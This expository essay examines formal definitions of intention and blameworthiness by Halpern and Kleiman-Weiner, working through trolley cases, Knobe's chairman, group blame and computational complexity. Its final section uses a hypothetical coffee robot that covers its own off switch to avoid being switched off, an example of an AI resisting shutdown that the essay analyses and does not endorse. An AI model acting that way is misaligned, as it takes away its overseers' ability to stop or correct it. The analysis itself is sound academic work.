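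The fit is good, but it is only weak evidence for the 2018 definition. The model was based on the 2015 account. With only two options and utility counted in lives, that account and the 2018 definition almost always agree, so no answer in the experiment could have favoured one over the other. All the configurations also used the simple side track. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people think throwing the switch is less permissible there, and they left the case with two switches for future work. None of the 11 stories included a harmful means, several benefits from one act or a choice of reference set, which are the cases where evidence for the 2018 definition is most needed.

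Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner claim little from these results. They cite the experiments to support the view that people consider utility when they judge permissibility. For example, more people approve of pulling the lever when it saves more lives. One could accept this claim about permissibility and still define intention quite differently.

### The chairman and the environment

A better-known experiment seems to count against any narrow view of side effects. The philosopher Joshua Knobe published it in 2003 in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*. He questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts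 the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

Most of those who read about the harm (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally.

The 2018 definition does not produce this difference. Suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman and the environment is worth nothing to him. Starting the programme is then worth 10 and dropping it is worth 0. If the profit were going to arrive anyway, dropping the programme would also be worth 10, so he intends to affect the profit. If the effect on the environment were going to happen anyway, the two values would stay at 10 and 0, so he does not intend that effect, whether it is good or bad. Ashton's extension does not produce the difference either, because the chairman is as sure of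 the help as of the harm.

| Side effect | 2018 definition | Ashton's extension | Knobe's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| harm to the environment | not intended | obliquely intended | 82% said "intentionally" |
| help to the environment | not intended | obliquely intended | 23% said "intentionally" |

The asymmetry also cannot come from uncertainty about what the chairman wants, although the answers about Hank might come from uncertainty about what Hank wants. The chairman says what he wants, and he says the same thing in both stories.

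Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German offered a different counterfactual account in *A Simple Definition of 'Intentionally'* (2021). On their view, people think that someone did something intentionally to the extent that it depended causally on how much he wanted it to happen, or not to happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep the agent's preferences fixed and ask what he would do if the outcome were already settled, whereas Quillien and German ask whether the outcome would have changed if his preferences had been different.

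The chairman's figures show how this could produce the asymmetry, since only the harm depended on his indifference. Suppose he had cared about the environment as much as many people do, so that harming it was worth −15 to him and helping it was worth 15. The harmful programme would then have been worth −5, and he would have dropped it. The helpful one would have been worth 25, and he would still have gone ahead.

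This explanation works only if people compare the chairman with someone who has ordinary concerns. A chairman who hated helping the environment would have dropped the helpful programme too, so under that comparison the help would also have depended on his attitude. Quillien and German address this with theories of how people judge causes, in which some counterfactual possibilities come to mind more readily than others. The standard of ordinary concern works much like the reference set in the 2018 definition, because someone has to specify which alternatives are relevant, but the alternatives here are attitudes the agent might have had rather than actions he might have taken.

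The same reasoning gives sensible answers about the plane owner and the bystander at the trolley switch. If the owner had valued his passengers' lives as he should, their deaths would have been worth far less than −99 to him and he would have left the bomb at home. He therefore killed them intentionally. The bystander who saves five people at the cost of one already gives the man's life ordinary weight. He would have left the lever alone only if he had valued that life nearly five times as much as each of the others, so the death does not depend on a lack of ordinary concern. The 2018 definition cannot distinguish the two cases, because the deaths in both are side effects by its test.

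### "Intentionally" and "in order to"

A defender of the 2018 definition can reply that Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, while the definition is about what a person acts *in order to* bring about. Even people who say he harmed it intentionally would presumably deny that he started the programme in order to harm it. Bratman had already argued, with his example of the two video games, that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it.

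Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2015. They wrote that an agent "intentionally" brings about all the outcomes he foresees, but intends only some of them. They also asked participants what Hank acted "in order to" achieve, which was the right question for their theory.

But if everything foreseen is intentional, the chairman also helped the environment intentionally, and 77% of those who read that story would not say so. Definition 4.1, which covers whether someone intended an action, has the same problem. One could call the chairman's action "harming the environment" and conclude that he intended it because it had the highest expected utility of his options. By the same argument, he intended to help the environment in the other story. Depending on which part of the framework one uses, either both side effects are intentional or neither is, so the framework cannot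 reproduce the difference people see between them.

The reply still seems right, though limited. Knobe's result doesn't show that people get purposes wrong, or that they think the chairman was aiming at the harm. It does narrow what the definition can be said to describe, but it is consistent with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's claim that the definition captures "significant aspects of natural language usage of the word 'intends'". Quillien and German's account is a better starting point for predicting whether people will say that a machine or a company harmed them intentionally.

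The reply would be weaker if moral disapproval also affected what people say about purposes, and the 2015 experiments leave this possibility open. Participants were most inclined to say that Hank acted in order to kill in some of the cases where killing seems hardest to justify, such as when he killed more people than he saved. The model explains this as a reasonable guess about his desires, but people who disapproved of what he did may also have been quicker to attribute a bad purpose to him. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell participants exactly what Hank wanted, as Knobe did with the chairman, and then ask what his purpose was in throwing the switch. If the answers still followed disapproval, the definition would have trouble accounting for what people say about purposes, as well as for their use of the word "intentionally".

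## Degrees of blameworthiness and their relation to intention

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent either intends an outcome or does not. Blame comes in degrees, so they measure it separately, with a number from 0 to 1. This degree of blameworthiness depends on how much the agent's action raised the probability of the outcome and how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently, but not on whether the agent intended the outcome. The plane owner did not intend his passengers' deaths, yet his degree of blameworthiness for them can be as high as 1, because they would have lived if he had left the bomb at home.

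### Probability, cost and weight

Let φ be an outcome, usually a bad one, and let a′ be something the agent could have done instead of a. The measure starts with the increase in probability

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \mid A \leftarrow a) - \Pr(\varphi \mid A \leftarrow a')\big).$$

If φ would have been at least as likely under a′, δ is 0.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a bystander leaves a lever alone, knowing that six people will certainly die as a result. If he had pulled it, five of them would still have died, but the sixth would have died with a probability of only 0.2. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the other five it is 0, because pulling the lever would not have helped them. The bystander is therefore blameworthy only for the death he might have prevented. δ also depends on how the outcome is described, since it is 0.8 for "all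 six die" but 0 for "at least five die."

Probability alone would be too harsh on Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Here δ is 1, but people do not usually blame someone for refusing to die. The measure therefore reduces δ when the alternative costs more than what the agent did. With c(a) for the cost of an action and N for a weight that must be larger than the cost of any available action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

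$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi}\;\frac{N - \max\big(c(a') - c(a),\,0\big)}{N}.$$

Suppose that dying has a cost of 90 and doing nothing has a cost of 0. If N is 100, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is (100 − 90)/100 = 0.1. If N is 1,000, it is 0.91, because a larger N gives less weight to cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation, so two people who agree on all the facts about Bob can reach very different numbers. Because N must exceed 90, Bob's degree never falls to 0, although many people would say he deserves no blame.

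The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value of db over all the alternatives, not only those in a reference set. Suppose Bob could also have shouted for help, at a cost of 5, with a 0.5 chance of saving Tom. If N is 100, shouting gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and giving up his life gives 0.1, so his degree is 0.475, and he is blameworthy mainly for not shouting. If N is 1,000, shouting gives about 0.5 and giving up his life gives 0.91, so his degree is 0.91.

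### Two definitions of cost

The cost of an action depends on *action-cost variables*, such as effort, time, emotional strain and danger. To calculate it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix these variables at the values the action would give them and leave everything else as it is in the causal setting. The full version defines the cost as the resulting expected loss of utility. The conference version instead uses the absolute value of the resulting world's utility, without averaging over settings.

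The full version and the conference version can assign very different costs to the same action. Suppose the bystander in the basic trolley problem leaves the lever alone and the five die, for a utility of −5, and the effort of pulling it counts as −0.1. Fixing only the effort gives a world worth −5.1. The cost of pulling the lever is then 0.1 in the full version and 5.1 in the conference version, which counts the five deaths as part of the cost of an action that would have prevented them.

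This often cancels out, because the formula uses the difference between two costs. Leaving the lever costs 5 in the conference version and 0 in the full one, and pulling it costs 0.1 more in both. But the conference version requires N to exceed 5.1 rather than 0.1, so the effort can reduce the degree of blameworthiness by only about 2%. It also requires the world with the fixed costs to have a utility of zero or less. Adding 10 to every utility would break that requirement, though it should make no difference. The full version avoids both problems.

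Neither version specifies which variables count as costs. If the insurance money the plane owner would have given up counted as a cost of 100, his degree of blameworthiness with N at 120 would be only about 0.17, so his greed would partly excuse him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice partly to the modeller, though their examples suggest that lost profits from a crime should not count.

### What the measure cannot separate

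In the basic trolley case, if we ignore the effort of pulling the lever, a bystander who pulls it raises the probability of the one man's death from 0 to 1. A bystander who leaves it alone raises the probability of the five deaths by the same amount. Each has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the deaths that follow from his choice, and the formula does not take the number of deaths into account.

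The degree of blameworthiness also doesn't distinguish a bystander who pulls the lever to save the five from one who pulls it because he hates the man on the side track. Both have a degree of 1 for the man's death and differ only in what they intend.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the first bystander fully blameworthy for the death, which may seem unfair because most people approve of what he did. They concede that others might use "responsible" for what they call "blameworthy". In that usage, the bystander is responsible for the death, but nobody should blame him for it.

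### Whose beliefs count

A driver has several bottles of beer, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. Suppose he thought the probability of an accident was only 0.001, while a sober person would have said 0.05. Suppose also that a taxi would have carried no risk and cost him little. His degree of blameworthiness is about 0.001 if calculated from his own beliefs and about 0.05 if calculated from the sober person's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think his own estimate is clearly the wrong one to use.

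Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion about a doctor who prescribes a drug he sincerely believes is harmless to a patient with a heart condition, who then dies. The literature sent to the doctor warned about this condition, but he was too lazy to read it. By his own probabilities δ is 0, so the right probabilities are the ones he would have had if he had read the warnings. The formula can be used with any probability distribution, so whoever applies it has to decide which beliefs the agent ought to have had.

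Some standard of reasonable belief seems unavoidable in judging blame. The driver's own beliefs might be enough if we look at his earlier decision to drink, since he was sober then and may have known what he was likely to do later. But this doesn't help with a doctor who never imagined that the leaflet contained anything important.

A corrected distribution is suitable for judging blame, but judging intention requires the beliefs the agent actually had. Suppose driving home was worth 5 more to the driver than taking a taxi, and an accident would be worth −1,000. Driving is then better than the taxi by 5 − 1 = 4 on his own estimate of the risk, but worse by 45 on the sober estimate. Using the sober estimate in Definition 4.1 would wrongly imply that he did not intend to drive, because driving was not the best option.

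The same question arises about costs. The rescuer who saved George instead of Tom and Jim valued his shoes at 10.5. With N at 20, his degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is (20 − 10.5)/20 = 0.475. If we think he should have valued the shoes at no more than 0.5, it is at least 0.975. Overvaluing his shoes should surely not halve his blame, so the costs need correcting as much as the probabilities do.

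Even with the sober estimate, the driver's degree of blameworthiness is only 0.05, and it would be the same if he had got home without hitting anyone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call blameworthiness purely prospective because it depends on what one could have expected before the action. They cite the psychologist Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the agent actually caused when deciding on punishment.

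### Praise requires intention

The same formula gives odd results for good outcomes. Suppose Bob could have shot Tom without any loss to himself, but does nothing. Compared with shooting, doing nothing raises the probability that Tom lives from 0 to 1, so Bob's degree of praiseworthiness for Tom's survival would be 1, though few people would praise him for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy action only with the default action, a₀, which is usually doing nothing.

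For an agent to be praiseworthy, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that the agent intended the good outcome. They don't require intention for blame. Knobe's chairman cared only about profit and intended neither to harm the environment nor to help it, so he can be blameworthy for the harm, but his degree of praiseworthiness for the help is 0.

High cost increases praise, since people admire someone who risks his life. But the cost should not count if the agent took it on for a different purpose. Suppose a man swims across a river to win a bet and delivers a letter on the other side. If he could have carried the letter over a bridge, the swim earns him no extra praise for the delivery. The formula handles this by using the lowest-cost action that is at least as effective as the one he chose.

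As printed in the full version, the degree of praiseworthiness for an intended outcome is

$$\delta + \max\Big(0,\ (1-\delta)\,\min_{a'} \frac{M - c(a_0) + c(a')}{M}\Big),$$

where δ compares a with a₀, M is a weight like N, and a′ ranges over the actions at least as effective as a. The text before the formula says that the result should be just δ when a costs no more than the default. But if a′ and a₀ cost the same, the fraction is M/M = 1, and the total is δ + (1 − δ) = 1. Someone who slightly improved another person's chances, at no cost to himself, would deserve the maximum praise.

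When the action costs more than the default, the total can exceed 1, which the formula was supposed to prevent. Suppose δ is 0.5, M is 100, and the least costly effective action costs 20 more than the default. The fraction is then 1.2, and the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1.

The first M in the numerator is probably a mistake. Without it, the fraction becomes (c(a′) − c(a₀))/M, and the total is 0.5 at equal cost and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 when the action costs 20 more. The "max(0, …)" is then also needed, to keep an action that costs less than the default from lowering the praise below δ. The conference version has only a tentative formula, which gives δ when the action costs no more than the default and otherwise multiplies δ by (M − c(a₀) + c(a))/M. In that version, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that the result can exceed 1 and leave the final definition to the full version.

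### Causation and backup plans

Causation is the part of moral responsibility that depends on what happened. An action can cause an outcome that would have occurred without it. For example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy was ready to shatter it with his own rock if she had not thrown. Suzy still caused the bottle to shatter. Asking whether the outcome would have occurred without the action therefore fails as a test of causation when something else was ready to bring it about.

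Halpern's definition of an actual cause has three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both occurred.
2. If the cause had been different, and some other facts had stayed as they actually were, the effect would not have occurred.
3. No smaller part of the cause meets these conditions.

Billy did not throw in the actual world. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy did not throw either, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Smaller causes are preferable because otherwise dropping a cigarette *and sneezing* would count as the cause of a fire.

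Harry Frankfurt used a backup of this kind in 1969 to attack the principle of alternative possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), this principle says that people are not morally responsible for an act they could not avoid. In Frankfurt's original story, retold in *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009), Black wants Jones to do something and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Philosophers still disagree about how much of the principle survives. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) defends a weaker version that requires only that the person was able to act otherwise on some occasion.

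In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Smith dead. If Jones does not poison Smith, Black will give Jones a gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons Smith of his own accord, and Smith dies. The poisoning is an actual cause by the same reasoning as for Suzy. If we hold fixed the fact that Black did not persuade Jones to shoot anyone, Smith would have lived if Jones had not poisoned him.

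Jones's degree of blameworthiness, δ, depends on what he believes about Black. Suppose Jones is sure that the poison will work and thinks that Black would succeed with probability q if Jones held back. Ignoring costs, δ is then 1 − q. It is 1 if Jones has never heard of Black (q = 0), 0.1 if q is 0.9, and 0 if he is certain that Black would succeed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend this result with a more realistic case, in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army will install however people vote. It seems reasonable that a voter who was certain of this would bear no blame for the outcome. They add that a voter could hardly be certain, so some blame would usually remain. The comparison is not entirely fair, because voting, unlike poisoning, is innocent in itself. Many people would hesitate to assign a poisoner a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for his victim's death just because he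 knew that someone had a backup plan.

### Does Jones still intend the death?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that Jones intends to kill Smith even when he is certain of the backup. Whether their definition gives this result depends on how Jones feels about shooting. Suppose Smith's death is worth 10 to Jones, poisoning −1 and shooting −3. Poisoning Smith is then worth 9 in total, and holding back is worth 7 because Jones would have to shoot him.

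| Effects of poisoning granted | What happens if Jones holds back | Utility | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black persuades him and he shoots Smith | 7 | no |
| Smith's death | Smith dies, but Jones still has to shoot | 7 | no |
| no shooting | Jones does not shoot and Smith lives | 0 | no |
| both | Smith dies and Jones does not shoot | 10 | yes |

Smith's death and the absence of a shooting form a minimal set, so Jones intends to affect both. Granting that Black does not step in has the same effect as granting that Jones does not shoot, and gives a second minimal set. Jones also intends the death itself, since he is certain that the poison will kill Smith. The claim is therefore correct on these figures. Jones poisons Smith because he wants Smith dead without having to shoot him.

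If Jones minds shooting exactly as much as poisoning, holding back is also worth 9. Because of this tie, the empty set passes clause (a), and the full version implies that he intends nothing by the poisoning. Under the inequalities of the conference version, he would still intend the death, because holding back would have to become strictly better, which happens only when both effects are granted. So under the full version, the claim that he intends the death assumes that he would rather poison Smith than shoot him, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not state.

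### Blame in groups

Backup plans are rare, but many harms would happen whatever any one person did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who all overfish until fish stocks collapse. Each expects the others to overfish, so each thinks his own restraint would hardly help.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, work through the case with 100 fishermen and a collapse if at least ten of them overfish. Suppose each fisherman thinks the other 99 each have an independent 0.2 chance of overfishing. His own choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish, so his δ is the probability of that, about 0.0017. This is much less than an equal share of the blame, which would be 0.01. If all 100 think the same way, their degrees add up to only 0.17. The total shrinks further if they expect more overfishing from one another.

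Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which could have prevented the collapse and so has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1. To divide this among individuals, they point to an earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern, who define a voter's responsibility for a result as 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's own vote became decisive. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to change sides first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If all 100 fishermen overfish, 90 others would have to stop before one man's choice determined whether the collapse happened, so each has a responsibility of 1/91.

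Friedenberg and Halpern instead start by calculating the blameworthiness of every possible group, using the original formula with two changes. The formula now compares probability distributions that the group could have brought about by coordinating, and the cost includes the cost of coordination. If no two fishermen speak the same language, this cost is so high that even the whole group's degree of blameworthiness is near 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, the degree is high.

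They then use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing gains among people who cooperate, to divide the group's blame among its members. A member's share is the amount by which they raise the group's degree of blameworthiness when they join, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose three fishermen could have prevented a collapse at no cost, but only the one who owns a radio could have organised the effort, and he needed at least one of the others. Any group that includes the owner and somebody else has a degree of blameworthiness of 1, and every other group has 0. The owner makes the difference when he joins second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so his share is 2/3. The other two have 1/6 each. With 100 fishermen in identical positions and a group degree of 1, each has the 0.01 that seemed right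 at the start.

The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a group's blame among its members that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, renaming the members must not change their shares, and if a member contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another, their share must not be smaller in the first case. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject the first requirement. Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and does not divide among them.

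Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's main example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. One member votes no, believing that each of the other six has a 0.6 chance of voting yes, which gives the bill a probability of about 0.544 of passing. If all seven applied social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.95. The bill's probability of passing would then rise by about 0.453, to about 0.998. The group's published degree of blameworthiness is 0.390, which fits a weight N of 5,000. The member's own share is 0.073, because switching her vote would have cost her 2,000. If it had cost only 500, her share would have been 0.120.

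If the committee member thinks pressure is less effective, the group's degree falls to 0.317 but her own share rises slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when the group can do less. A member with the same beliefs who votes *yes* still has a share of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. These shares cannot be added across the committee, because each is calculated from a different member's beliefs and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the calculation to use society's view of reasonable beliefs and costs instead, which would apply the same beliefs and costs to everyone.

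### Three components without a formula

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not say how causation, blameworthiness and intention combine into a judgment of moral responsibility, because they find it unclear how to combine intention with degree of blame. The cases so far show why a simple rule would be hard to find.

| Agent | Did he cause a death? | Degree of blameworthiness | Did he intend the death? |
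|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander who saves the five | yes | 1 | no |
| Bystander who hates the man | yes | 1 | yes |
| Jones, certain of Black's backup and averse to shooting | yes | 0 | yes |
| Bob, who could save Tom only by dying (N = 100) | yes | 0.1 | no |
| Drunk driver who kills a pedestrian | yes | 0.05 | no |
| Drunk driver who gets home safely | no | 0.05 | no |

If we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, multiplying the three numbers would excuse both the drunk driver who kills someone, because he intended no harm, and Jones, because his degree of blameworthiness is 0. Adding them would give Jones and the bystander who saves the five a score of 2 each, placing both above the drunk driver. Keeping the components separate at least lets us see that these agents, if they did wrong, did so in different ways.

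The psychologist Bernard Weiner distinguished causality, responsibility and blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that his "responsibility" corresponds roughly to their blameworthiness, and his "blame" to their blameworthiness together with intention. On this definition, the bystander who hates the man would be to blame, but the one who saves the five would not. However, the drunk driver could not be blamed either, since he did not intend the accident.

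### Rival accounts of responsibility

Other authors do combine the components, though they mostly leave out intended outcomes. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and Van Hees (2012) focus on whether one could reasonably have demanded that the agent act otherwise. In a draft of that article (2009), they set three conditions for responsibility: the agent must have chosen autonomously, his conduct must have been a causal factor in the outcome, and he must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

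They use Wright's NESS test (a necessary element of a sufficient set) for the causal condition. For the last condition, they compare the *avoidance potential* of the agent's options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe avoidance potential as roughly the probability that an action does not result in the outcome. In the draft, it is instead the number of feasible situations in which the agent would not be a *cause* of the outcome, even if the outcome happens anyway.

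The difference matters when two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, each sure that the other will shoot. Neither could have saved the victim, so δ is 0 for both. But each could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting, so Braham and van Hees hold both responsible.

The two accounts also treat cost differently. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the cost of an alternative reduces blame by degrees. In the other account, cost decides whether the alternative counts at all. A driver who hands over his car to an armed robber is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because he had no reasonable alternative. Bob would presumably have no responsibility for Tom's death on this account, which many people will find more natural than the formula's 0.1.

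Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, agrees with Braham and van Hees about the snipers but thinks avoiding causation should be a secondary aim. In his main example, a bomb has two switches. It explodes if the first switch is on, regardless of the second, and also if only the second is on. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his partner will turn on the first switch, and he turns on the second to make sure the bomb explodes. The partner leaves the first switch off, and the bomb explodes.

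The assassin raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, and he is surely responsible for it. Yet he also lowered the probability that his own choice would cause it. Turning on the second switch causes the explosion only if the first is off (probability 0.4). Leaving it off would have caused the explosion if the first was on (probability 0.6), because one detonator works only when the first switch is on and the second is off. He would therefore be excused under a rule that required people only to avoid being causes.

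Beckers therefore holds an agent responsible for an outcome he caused if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. If there was no such alternative, the agent is still responsible if another option would have left the outcome equally likely but made him less likely to cause it. This second condition covers a firing squad of ten soldiers who are each certain that the others will shoot. If only δ mattered, none of them would be responsible for the death, which Beckers considers unacceptable. Friedenberg and Halpern's method would also blame the squad, but only if the soldiers could have coordinated a refusal at an acceptable cost. Beckers's definition doesn't require that they could have coordinated, because each soldier could have made himself less likely to cause the death by not shooting.

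Beckers defines the degree of blameworthiness as the increase in the outcome's probability plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it. Each member of the firing squad then has a degree of α. The same goes for Jones if he is certain of Black's backup, since by Beckers' definition of causation the poisoning causes the death, whereas merely holding back would not. This is an improvement for anyone who thinks a poisoner's degree should not be 0, though the choice of α is as open as the choice of N.

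Part of the disagreement is about causation. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B pulls the trigger, or if C shoots. C will shoot only if B does not pull the trigger. A loads the gun, B does not pull the trigger, and C shoots. By Halpern's definition, A's loading is part of a cause of the death, because the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger. Beckers thinks this is a mistake, since B never used the gun. His definition, a refinement of the NESS test, does not count the loading as part of a cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could accept his definition without changing their other definitions, which do not rely on any particular account of causation.

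Beckers' comparison also attributes to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner a definition of responsibility that they never gave. He constructs it by combining Halpern's account of causation with the requirement that δ be greater than 0, leaving out cost and intention. His own definition leaves them out too, so under it Bob is responsible for Tom's death to a degree of at least 1. Beckers accepts this because he treats responsibility as weaker than blame. He holds that an account of blame would also have to consider costs, harm and perhaps intention, which he leaves to future work.

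## Applying the definition to artificial agents

A coffee-fetching robot might cover its own off switch before setting out, either to stop people switching it off or only to keep out dust. In a similar example from Ward and colleagues, a robot resists being switched off as an intended means of delivering the coffee. To reach that conclusion with Definition 4.4, an assessor has to supply the robot's causal model, probabilities and utilities, as well as a reference set.

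Suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, moving the cover lowers its utility by 1, and the robot assigns a 0.3 probability to being switched off by someone if the switch is exposed. Covering the switch then has an expected utility of 9, and leaving it exposed has an expected utility of 7. If the robot were going to stay on anyway, leaving the switch exposed would be worth 10, which is more than the 9 from covering it, so the robot covers the switch in order to stay on. The 0.3 has to be the robot's own estimate, even if the real chance is much lower, just as the drunk driver's intentions depended on his own estimate of the risk.

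A second robot is sure that nobody will touch the switch, but it values keeping dust out at 2. Covering the switch is then worth 11 and leaving it exposed is worth 10. Guaranteeing that this robot stays on changes neither figure, so it covers the switch only because of the dust, even though it behaves exactly like the first robot.

### Where the beliefs and utilities come from

Ashton lists ten prerequisites for asking what an algorithm intends. They include a causal model that the agent uses to predict the results of its actions, and an aim, meaning that it prefers at least one state of the world to others. He also requires an objective causal model to compare with the agent's. An agent with a badly mistaken model may be reckless without intending harm, and judging how mistaken the model is requires a better one.

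Programs are in one way easier to judge than people, because an expert can inspect them. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Inspection helps much more with a planner that stores its predictions than with *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring rewards without explicitly predicting what they will cause. Ashton thinks that such programs still plan implicitly, because later rewards affect their earlier choices. He doubts that a program intends the results of its actions while it is trying them at random to find out what they do.

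The utilities raise a similar problem. A trained agent can end up pursuing something other than what its programmers rewarded, as the video game experiments described below show, so an assessor who copies the programmers' reward function may get the agent's utilities wrong.

### Using the definition to plan

A court or an investigator asks, after the event, what an agent intended. An agent can also apply the definition to its own plans before it acts, and discard any plan in which it would intend harm. Ashton states his own definition of direct intent in both the present and the past tense, so that hindsight cannot change the answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect an artificial agent to rely mainly on the forward-looking notions, especially blameworthiness.

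A filter based on intention alone would be unsafe, because it would not block the plane owner's bomb on account of the passengers' deaths. Ashton's broader condition, which counts a result as aimed at if some other action would make it less likely, would make the filter too restrictive. He warns that a car that always minimised harm might never leave the garage.

Blameworthiness avoids both extremes, but the planner has to apply it to the right unit, whether a single action or a whole policy. Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.001 chance of injuring someone on each trip, and staying at home carries no risk. Ignoring costs, the robot's degree of blameworthiness for an injury on any one trip is 0.001. For a policy of making 1,000 such trips, it is about 0.63, the chance of at least one injury. Ashton makes the same point about recklessness, noting that automation can turn a tiny risk into a near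 certainty.

The reference set creates a less obvious problem. Suppose that someone is blocking the coffee robot's way. Locking her in a cupboard is worth 9 to the robot, tripping her up is worth 8, and waiting for her to move is worth 5. The robot first considers locking her up. If she were going to end up in the cupboard anyway, waiting would be worth 10, because the robot would have a clear path without any effort. The robot would therefore intend to lock her up, so the filter rejects the plan.

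Next it considers tripping her, which is worth 8. If the rejected plan, worth 9, is still in the reference set, the empty set passes clause (a), so the robot counts as intending nothing and the filter accepts the plan to trip her. A planner therefore has to remove each rejected plan from the reference set before it tests the next one. The filter then compares tripping her only with waiting, and rejects it as well.

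### How hard the calculation is

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that a computer can calculate a degree of blameworthiness, or decide whether an agent intended an action, in *polynomial time*. The running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, measured here by the number of causal settings and actions. But the number of settings can be very large, since twenty independent yes-or-no uncertainties give more than a million.

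Deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is harder, because one has to find a set of variables that passes clause (a) and then check that no smaller part of it does. Questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. The hardest of them are *Σ₂ᵖ-complete*, and computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time method can solve those. Under Halpern's definition of cause, deciding whether an action is part of a cause is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended to bring about an outcome is too.

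Their paper contains no proof, but a short argument appears to settle the matter for the full version. Take any question of this form in which x and y are lists of yes-or-no values, and call the condition ψ(x, y). Now imagine an agent who can either switch on a whole row of lights or leave them all off. The row has two lights for each value in x (one for "yes" and one for "no"), one light for each value in y, and an extra light, w. Switching on the row is worth 1 to the agent. Leaving it alone is worth 1 if exactly one light in each x pair nevertheless comes on and one of these conditions holds:

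- w and all the y lights are on.
- w is off, and ψ fails for the x and y that the lights represent.

Otherwise, leaving the row alone is worth 0. Granting a set of effects then means choosing which lights come on. A minimal set that includes w must include every y light and one light from each x pair, which determines an x. A smaller set can pass only if it has the same x, leaves w off, and gives a y for which ψ fails. So w belongs to a minimal set exactly when some x has no such y, which is the condition in the original question.

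A general method for finding intentions would therefore answer every question in the class. Since the lights are certain to come on, intending to affect w is the same as intending to bring it about that w is on. The definition of intention has the "there is a set such that for every subset" form, so the problem of finding intentions also belongs to the class, and the conjecture holds. The argument assumes that the model's equations and utilities are written as formulas, since a table of every possible world would be enormous.

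Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect practical cases to be easier, because few outcomes usually matter to an agent. If no minimal set contains more than k variables, the running time is polynomial in the number of variables and actions, with degree k. With 30 variables and k = 3, there are 4,526 sets to consider instead of more than a billion. But a small k does not suit agents with many small reasons, such as the terrorist who valued each of a hundred deaths, for whom every minimal set contained ninety-five of them.

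The problem can be hard even when the utilities are simple. Under the additive rule, suppose that all the values are whole numbers and one benefit is worth 1. The agent intends that benefit only if some of the other benefits add up to exactly the utility lost by acting. Deciding whether any do is the *subset-sum problem*. No known method solves it quickly in every case, though it is easy when the numbers are small.

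### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching the agent

An assessor can apply the behavioural definition of Ward and colleagues without knowing the agent's beliefs or utilities. They represent the agent by a *policy oracle*, a function that gives the policy the agent would adopt in each altered version of its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome, possibly along with others, but would keep its original policy if any part of the guarantee were missing.

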